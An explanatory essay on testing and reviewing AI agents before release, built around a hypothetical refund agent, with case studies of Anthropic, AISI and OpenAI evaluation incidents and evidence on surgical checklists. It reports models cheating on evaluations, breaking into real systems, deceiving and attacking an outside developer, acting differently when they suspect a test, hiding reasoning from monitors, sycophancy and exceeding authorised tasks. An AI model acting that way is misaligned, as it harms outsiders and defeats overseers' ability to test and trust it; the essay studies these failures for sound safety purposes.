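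Deciding whether an agent behaved correctly is known as the test oracle problem. It is harder for agents than for ordinary software because many replies can be acceptable, and because the final reply may look fine even if an earlier step was wrong. The refund agent might open the wrong customer's record, correct the mistake and then answer properly, and only the trajectory would show this. Commercial tools already record trajectories, but Huo and colleagues say that developers rarely turn their findings from them into automatic checks.

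An agent can also pass a test by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all its evaluations of what models can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has instead exploited a flaw in the task or its environment. If the retailer's test counts closed refund requests, an agent could score well by closing them without paying anyone.

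Finally, the result holds only if the system stays the same, so after fixing a leak, the engineers need to test again with new requests. If they keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes the same 30,000 requests, they have fitted the instructions to them, and the result is no longer a fair estimate of how the agent will treat other customers.

### An internet connection nobody checked

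Test results also depend on the test conditions, and a written record of those conditions can be wrong. This happened to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2026.

Anthropic regularly tests its models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It normally runs these without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released products, to measure what the model itself can do. This is safe only if the exercise is sealed off from real computers. In the exercises described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access. The paper attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the exercises. Neither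 company knew that the connection was open.

Some of the models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic began looking for such cases only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, the earliest from April. It initially reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

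If the preparations had included a checklist item such as "the test environment has no internet access", both companies could have ticked it in good faith. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every possible internet connection before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A basic check takes little effort. An engineer tries to open an outside website from the test machine and records what happens. Similarly, before the retailer tests the refund agent, its engineers should try to send a message from the test environment to a real address and make a payment to a real card, and confirm that both attempts fail.

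For the first review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. They included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

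Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity and from its model training environments. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The wider search found all four incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample for checking its accuracy. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, and incidents it didn't know about might look different.

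Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how reliably the models act as intended. The models had often written that the systems they were attacking were simulated, and Anthropic took these statements as their actual beliefs. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said. The same problem affects automated checks. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the most serious case because they accepted the model's claim that no real system was at risk.

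### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. If it does, a pass shows only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves the rest of the time.

In some tests, models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model passes 3,000 tests but shows suspicion in 96% of them, only 120 passes come from runs without suspicion. If suspicion changes its behaviour, the upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use is 3/120, or 1 in 40, instead of 1 in 1,000. Even 1 in 40 is optimistic,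 because those 120 runs may be unusual in other ways.

The 96% doesn't show how often suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic came closer to measuring this when it examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three of its recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that readers most need to know whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and by how much, which this figure doesn't show. That seems right, because a reviewer can ignore awareness that only makes the model's replies more formal, but if awareness stops the model from attacking someone, the test result is close to worthless.

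Testers have started to discount their own clean results, partly because models may know they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for Anthropic and others, found no egregious misalignment in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought the results provided little evidence about its alignment, according to Anthropic's report on the model, as quoted in a forum post by Ivanov. AISI found that two later Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research. It called this encouraging, but noted that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

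It may get harder to tell when a model suspects it is being tested, because testers often look for signs of suspicion in its written reasoning, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news article on AISI's December findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most.

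A refund agent is probably less likely than a frontier model in a cyberattack exercise to detect that it is being tested. But if every test customer is called "Test User" and lives at 1 Example Street, the agent may well detect the test, and it may handle the data more carefully as a result. The retailer can use realistic invented names and addresses, and later compare recordings of live conversations with those from the tests to see whether the agent behaves differently.

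### Why newer models did better in a replay

AISI and Anthropic disagreed over a July 2026 test because of the uncertainty about evaluation awareness. AISI was running capture-the-flag exercises with safeguards off. Unlike Anthropic, it had connected the models to the internet on purpose, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains. Its security team then noticed unusual data transfers. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI found actions outside the permitted scope in ten of 122 runs across seven models. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it deceived and tried to attack a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

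Some of the exercises were also flawed because their instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to use that network in seven of its ten runs with these instructions. The flaw makes the test a poor measure of how well the model solves such exercises, but the results do show what the model does when it can't succeed within the rules.

AISI investigated by replaying the test in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe editing the summary the model had written of its own work just before the attack, then letting the model continue. Some edits made it clearer that the developer was a real person. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 such edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

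They separately asked each model whether the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they had said it would. A team that tests a model by asking it about the rules may therefore learn little about how it will act. The retailer's agent could answer correctly every time it is asked whether it may disclose a neighbour's phone number, but a recorded conversation in which it had a chance to disclose one would be much better evidence.

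Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind and ran eight models through them:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack on an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
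| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Release reviewers who saw only the percentages would treat the two models as equally safe.

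The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI's researchers wouldn't attribute the improvement to training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, which Mythos 5 had done in only 2% of runs.

Some experimental evidence supports Anthropic's position. When Anthropic investigated the earlier incidents, it found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning in an evaluation it had kept out of the training. This is better evidence than a comparison of old and new models, which differ in many ways. But a model might learn to recognise that evaluation as a test. Anthropic was also cautious about its own replays, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings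 were simulated.

The two positions are compatible, because training could have improved the models while their awareness of being tested exaggerated the improvement. But AISI's caution is the better guide for a release decision, because a reviewer needs to know how the newer models would behave if they didn't suspect a test, and AISI's researchers can't say. Testers could try to find out by making the scenarios more realistic, or by suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion, then checking whether its behavior gets worse.

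Test results depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's replay of one incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in 1% of runs or fewer. The two organisations used different exercises and counted different things, but a developer that ran only one of these tests could have reached a very different conclusion about its model than if it had run only the other.

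### Faults that tests find well

Tests are arguably more useful for finding faults than for proving that a system is safe, because a failure needs much less interpretation than a pass. The AISI and Anthropic replays showed serious faults in several models, even though the replays were artificial and some of the models suspected this. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

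Tests find common faults with little effort. If an agent fails on average once in 100 requests, 300 independent requests have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. Tests are also good at finding errors in ordinary software, such as a lookup tool's failure to check the customer's account number, because these errors recur under the same conditions. Engineers can also compare two versions of an agent on the same requests, which will often show when an update has made something worse, even if neither version's true failure rate is known.

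Known hazards also take little effort to test for. If courier's notes appear in one request in 500, the agent would have to leak in one in 20 of those conversations to reach the retailer's limit of one leak in 10,000 through the notes alone. About 60 clean conversations involving such notes would rule out a rate that high, compared with 30,000 if the engineers drew requests at random. The engineers could run this check in a morning, though they would still need tests for other kinds of leak.

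Engineers can easily find some faults without defining the perfect reply. Huo and colleagues recommend metamorphic testing, in which engineers change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. The retailer's engineers could change one customer's address in the test database and repeat another customer's request. If the new address appears in the second customer's reply, the first customer's data has leaked. The engineers could also use fault injection, another established method, to make the lookup tool time out or return half a record and see what the agent does.

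Tests are much worse at finding rare faults and unanticipated situations than common, expected ones, which is one reason to release a system in stages. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how badly its models could behave in the misconfigured exercises. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, which improves its chance of catching that fault next time.

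The retailer's engineers could therefore start by testing the agent on a few hundred varied requests, the courier's notes and some deliberate breakdowns, and fix any failures they find. They would gain little by paying for 30,000 requests to measure the leak rate of an agent that fails one time in 50.

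## Running the review and deciding on release

The retailer's engineers have finished testing. The agent leaked once in 60,000 realistic requests, which meets the limit, and it passed the other four items. But two support workers who tried it for an afternoon think it gives in too easily when a customer gets angry. They can't point to a rule it broke, and the checklist has no item on giving in. The release reviewers have to decide how much the workers' opinion should count when the agent has passed all five items.

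OpenAI faced a very similar choice in April 2025 and later said it had chosen wrongly. A good procedure can still lead to a bad decision, but it can make sure the right people hear the doubts in time to act on them.

### When to hold a review

For some risks, a review just before the public launch is too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that before a model is released, staff could misuse it, it could act against its developer's intentions, or thieves could steal its weights. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier and to forecast them before training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly claims that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company. This is plausible, since a developer's own staff may let a model work on the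 company's code and training systems.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the timing of safeguards to what a model can do. If a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. When the misalignment safeguards are required therefore depends heavily on what counts as large-scale. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

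Delaying only the public release can backfire. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against it unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, staff can use the model to build a stronger one while the public knows less and less about what the company has. This concern is weaker when the main danger is misuse by customers, because a delay keeps the model away from them.

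The retailer faces the same problem on a much smaller scale. If the team tests the agent on the live database, engineers may see addresses they shouldn't, and the agent may pay out real money. A short review before internal use could cover the lookup tool and the off-switch, with fuller reviews before the limited and general releases.

Major changes need a review too, and the retailer should list in advance which changes count as major: a new version of the model, new instructions, a new tool, wider permissions or a tenfold increase in requests. A list is safer than relying on how much the engineers expect the agent's behaviour to change, because the review is meant to check those expectations too. OpenAI, for example, expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, to be fairly subtle. When a listed change occurs, the expiry column of the checklist shows which items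 need new evidence.

### Presenting, challenging and deciding

The lead engineer should present the case for the refund agent, since nobody knows it better, but shouldn't also decide, having spent months on it. The decision could go to the operations director, who will have to answer for a late launch as well as for a leak. The retailer also needs a challenger, perhaps an engineer from the payments team who didn't work on the agent and whose manager gains nothing from the launch. The review might go like this:

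1. Three working days before the meeting, the lead engineer sends everyone the completed checklist, the test recordings and a list of anything that has changed since the tests.
2. The challenger checks two items against the recordings, then spends a day trying to make the agent fail.
3. Everyone who tested the agent, including the support workers, writes down whether they would release it and why, before hearing anyone else's view.
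4. At the meeting, the lead engineer begins with the failures and doubts, and the challenger responds.
5. The operations director approves the release, approves it with conditions, delays it or refuses it, and writes down the reasons the same day.

Writing down opinions before the meeting takes each person about ten minutes and is probably the most valuable of these steps. If the director opens by praising the test results, a support worker with a vague worry is likely to keep quiet.

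Instead of having one person decide, the retailer could give several people a veto each. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines let any of several senior leaders stop a training run. Vetoes stop more bad systems, but they also block more good ones. Suppose five managers each have an even chance of noticing a serious fault, and each wrongly object to one good system in ten. If they judged independently, they would miss only 3% of faulty systems but block 41% of good ones. Managers who have all read the same checklist don't judge independently, so both effects would be smaller in practice. Needless delays may well be worth accepting for a training run that could end in catastrophe. A refund agent hardly justifies five vetoes, but the retailer could reasonably let the head of customer data veto a release over data leaks alone.

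### Review at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends which safeguards a release needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Leaders who overrule the safety advice at least have to do so knowingly, and the board has a specific decision to ask about. But the group only advises, and its members work with the people whose launches they may hold up.

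OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, supplements these rules. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations. The more useful addition for a release review is that if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. The retailer could record such a condition in one sentence: "This approval lapses if we find any more merged customer records."

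OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, which is where it belongs when the possible harm is severe. One gap in the document is that it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

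Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a section on how the company reviews models before internal deployment. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decisions on deployment under the October 2024 version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic also has reviewers challenge its risk reports. In October 2025, it published a trial report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The report listed its authors and internal reviewers separately, and Anthropic used the exercise to try out internal and external review. For a later report on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic let an internal Stress-Testing Team and technical staff read the passages it had removed from the public version and comment on the removals. This is a good precaution because a company could otherwise hide a weak argument by calling it confidential.

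The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model can read a long document in minutes and may find errors that tired people miss. But Anthropic trained Claude, and the assessment is partly about whether models like Claude are trustworthy, so its review shouldn't replace a human challenger's. Outsiders can't easily tell how often reviewers at either company have changed a decision.

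### Assessors inside and outside the team

The people who built the refund agent can test it fastest and know where it is likely to fail, but they can also miss flaws that come from their own assumptions. An engineer who assumes that each customer record belongs to one person will probably write test data in which this is true.

An outsider is less likely to share the assumption, but has to learn how the agent works. If this takes the payments engineer a week, and the team produces a new version every two weeks, reviewing could take half of the engineer's time. The retailer will be tempted to shorten the reviews, and a challenger with only an hour will mostly have to believe what the team says.

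The retailer can get some of both advantages by having the builders run the tests and the outsider write part of them. The payments engineer could prepare 200 requests that the team doesn't see until the agent has answered them. But an outsider whose bonus depends on the launch date has much the same incentives as the product team.

Developers can also bring in people from other organisations. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have evaluators inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators can learn more about a model than a tester who receives it a few weeks before launch, but they depend on Anthropic to keep giving them access.

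### Minimum test periods

Test results often arrive just before a planned launch. A minimum testing period is one way to protect testers from deadline pressure. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

According to the same compilation, METR received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before its release on 7 August. METR spent three weeks on active evaluation and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days, including a weekend, to act on them. That is long enough to postpone a launch but probably not to fix a serious fault in a model. A minimum period should therefore include time to respond to the results as well as to produce them.

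In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model internally to help create the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. That is less time than METR spent evaluating GPT-5, so it isn't much time to find a well-hidden problem. The trial could still show whether a company can keep to such a rule while its competitors don't wait.

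Completing a fixed review period isn't evidence that a system is safe, because a team could spend 90 days running the wrong tests. If the company instead releases a system as soon as it meets the acceptance criteria, the team has a reason to test efficiently, and a low-risk system doesn't have to wait as long as a dangerous one. But the team also has a reason to prefer easy tests, and the criteria can't cover faults that nobody has thought of.

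The retailer could require both the 60,000 test requests and a pilot. In a 14-day pilot with 500 real requests a day, or 7,000 in all, an agent that leaks at exactly the limit of one in 10,000 has about a 50% chance of finishing without a leak. The pilot would have to run for 60 days with no leaks to show, by itself, that the rate is below the limit. A 14-day pilot therefore can't replace the test requests, but it gives the agent time to encounter situations the engineers didn't think of, such as the rush after a sale or a fraudster who returns with a more convincing story.

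The retailer also needs to decide beforehand which changes restart the 14 days. Engineers will put off small repairs until after the launch if every change restarts the count, but they could replace the whole model on day 13 if none do.

### Conditions, exceptions and dissent

Because refusing a release is expensive, reviewers who can only approve or refuse will sometimes approve a system they have real doubts about. Conditional approval gives them another option. Anthropic did something like this when it delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei explains that the company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

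Conditions become less urgent after launch, and the engineers who promised to finish the work may already be on another project. The retailer can make missed conditions less likely by enforcing them in software. If the agent may handle only 500 requests a day until the night shift passes its drills, the system should automatically send any requests over that limit to a person. Conditions that software can't enforce each need an owner and a deadline, and the agent should go back to internal use if a condition isn't met by its deadline.

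When the retailer makes an exception for a failed item, the record should give the result, the reason, who approved the exception and when it ends. The retailer should also count its exceptions across reviews, because nobody would notice a pattern from a single record. If it has waived the item on stored logs at four of its last five reviews, either the criterion is too strict or the reviewers have stopped taking it seriously.

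Dissenters should write their own entries in the record, because people taking minutes tend to soften "I would not release this" into "the team discussed some concerns". It also helps to ask dissenters what would change their minds. The two support workers might accept the agent if it turns down at least 95 of 100 angry customers who aren't entitled to a refund. The engineers can test that in a day. If the agent refunds 22 of the 100, the director has a good reason to delay the release, and the team adds a sixth item to the checklist. If the workers can't think of a test, the director should still reply to them in writing, since a worry can be justified before anyone knows how to measure it.

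A company needs a separate channel for reporting broken rules. Anthropic (2026) lists a policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy and on preventing retaliation against people who report it. Such a channel wouldn't help the support workers, because the retailer could release a badly flawed agent without breaking its own rules.

### The GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A week later, the company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

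Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety evaluations, asked experts to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process included no test for it. The company released the model on the basis of the good quantitative results, despite a few people's unease.

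The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy, because people tend to like being agreed with. The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So the trial partly measured how well the model did what the new reward had trained it to do.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.

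In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

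| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the company's tests | Generally good, but no test covered sycophancy | Below the company's standards for alignment |
| Other evidence | Trial users liked it, but some experts felt that something was off | Press reports of deception and of exceeding authorised tasks |
| Decision | Release | Shelve the planned release |
| What happened next | OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days | OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |

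OpenAI may have learned its lesson, but its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show what it would do with a model that passes the tests and still makes experienced people uneasy. The 2025 promise was about models of that kind. Astra had failed a test, which made the decision easier in one important respect.

The possible harm was different too. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, although it couldn't undo bad decisions users had already made on the new version's advice. An agent that exceeds its authority might delete files or break into another company's systems before anyone can withdraw it, so there is more reason to hold it back.

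Outsiders can't know how close GPT-6.1 Astra came to passing, or whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results. They don't know whether anyone at the review argued for release, whether staff kept using the model internally, or how much of it went into GPT-6.2 Astra. They also don't hear about every model that only just passed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits that claim, but the claim is the company's own. OpenAI did explain, after the GPT-4o update went wrong, what evidence it had before the launch and why it discounted the experts. A similar account of a cancelled launch would be more useful than another general promise, because other companies could compare their own standards with it.

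### The pauses of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced in Amodei's essay that it was holding back at several stages. News reports sometimes confused these delays. Johnson's article opens by describing a six-week pause on the release of Anthropic's latest model, but *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) makes clear that the six weeks apply to training.

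The pause on releases is a separate decision that applies to the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said Anthropic paused because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had previously kept Mythos from general release for four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*.

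Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so the delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

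The release pause depends on the quality of the classifiers, while the training delay has a minimum length and ends with a judgement. In both cases, Anthropic decides for itself whether it has done enough. Its limits on internal use partly answer the objection that staff can keep using a dangerous model during a release pause, though staff still had some access to the model while the company tested it.

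Amodei describes such delays as costly. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement, which suggests that a company can announce a pause without investors punishing it. The delays may still have been costly, since investors may have had other reasons to buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sceptical about Anthropic's record. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but thinks that it doesn't always do so, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. An outsider who sees only the announcement can't easily tell whether a pause was voluntary or forced.

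OpenAI paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models after its models escaped from a test environment that summer. Developers need evaluations to find out whether a model is safe, but one that can't contain a model during a test has good reason to fix the test environment first.

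## How checklists turn into box-ticking

A release review is reliable only if the checklist it examines is accurate. Suppose the head of support ran two off-switch drills, assumed that four more would go the same way, and recorded six successes. The operations director would approve the refund agent on false evidence, and the challenger would find out only by happening to pick that item.

AI developers have published very little about how often safety checklists turn into box-ticking. Surgery provides better evidence, because thousands of hospitals adopted much the same checklist within a few years, and researchers could compare deaths before and after.

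### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Death rates fell from 1.5% (roughly 56 patients) to 0.8% (roughly 32), and complication rates fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

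At one of the poorer hospitals, the reason for the improvement is fairly clear. Staff had been giving antibiotics at the right time to 30% of the patients who needed them. With the checklist this rose to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At a hospital in a richer country, staff were already carrying out all six tracked safety measures for 94% of patients, and this figure hardly changed, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, though the researchers had no way to measure this. Or staff may have taken more care because they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but the teams presumably knew about the study either way.

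The study also had no control group of hospitals that carried on without the checklist. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, but the fall was statistically significant by itself at only three.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures before the checklist with 106,370 after it, at 101 hospitals. The comparison used a three-month period ending three months before each hospital introduced the checklist and another starting three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

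The checklist may still have had some effect. If the fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in the second period. The confidence interval runs from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher, which rules out anything close to the halving found in the first study. The Ontario study was easily large enough to detect a drop of that size.

### Why the two studies disagree

One explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist summarised an editorial about the study by Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The province did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of education programme.

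A Dutch study that Urbach and colleagues discuss seems to support this explanation. Staff at one hospital fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for those patients, but not for patients whose checklist was partly complete or blank. But teams are most likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is also most likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably accounts for much of the difference. An AI company could make the same mistake by comparing releases with complete checklists to those without, since most rushed launches would probably be in the second group.

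Five years later, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, by Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, set out both sides' arguments. In it, Haynes and Gawande, who had worked on the first study, object that the Ontario researchers measured the results too soon. They also point out that most of the procedures were minor ones that few patients die from. Neither objection settles the matter. Among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, which wasn't significant either, and longer comparison periods gave similar results. The first study also began counting in the first week of checklist use and found a large effect almost immediately.

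Haynes and Gawande have better evidence from places that supported their staff. In Scotland, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no similar fall among patients who didn't have operations. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but not at the state's other hospitals. Urbach and Dimick reply that South Carolina as a whole showed no effect, and that hospitals able to finish a long voluntary programme differ from the rest in many ways. The only randomised trial they knew of covered just two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Its analysis also left out patients whose teams hadn't followed the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*,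 a 2016 review of 25 studies, reported mixed results.

The first study probably overstated the benefit, and Ontario's hospitals probably used the checklist less well than they reported, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. The two sides disagree less than the debate suggests. Haynes and Gawande accept that a checklist may work mainly for teams that are already capable of improving, and Urbach and Dimick still want hospitals to use it, for the sake of teamwork. For AI, the most useful lesson from Ontario's 98% completion rate is that a regulator or chief executive who demands high rates will probably get them, whether or not safety improves.

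### What observers saw

Several researchers have checked hospitals' reports against what staff did. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) covers 854 operations at ten hospitals, watched by trained observers. Most of the observers were ordinary operating-room staff, so the surgical teams had no reason to suspect they were being watched. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) studies a children's hospital. *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room* (Melekie and Getahun, 2015) examines the records of 282 operations at the University of Gondar Hospital in Ethiopia.

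| Where | What the hospitals reported | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hospitals in Colorado (Biffl and colleagues) | Over 90% of hospitals answering a state survey had introduced the checklist | Doctors took an active part in 71% of observations |
| A children's hospital (Levy and colleagues) | Staff completed the part before the first incision in 100% of operations | Teams did most of its items differently from how the checklist intended, or not at all |
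| Five UK hospitals, 294 operations (a study that Biffl and colleagues summarise) | Staff used the checklist in 95% of operations | Teams shared all the required information in 55% |
| University of Gondar Hospital (Melekie and Getahun) | Staff used the checklist in 100% of operations | 40% of the records contained a checklist, and 25% contained one with every box ticked |

The Gondar researchers looked only at paperwork, so even the 25% figure is based only on which boxes were ticked, and they can't tell how many of those ticks were accurate.

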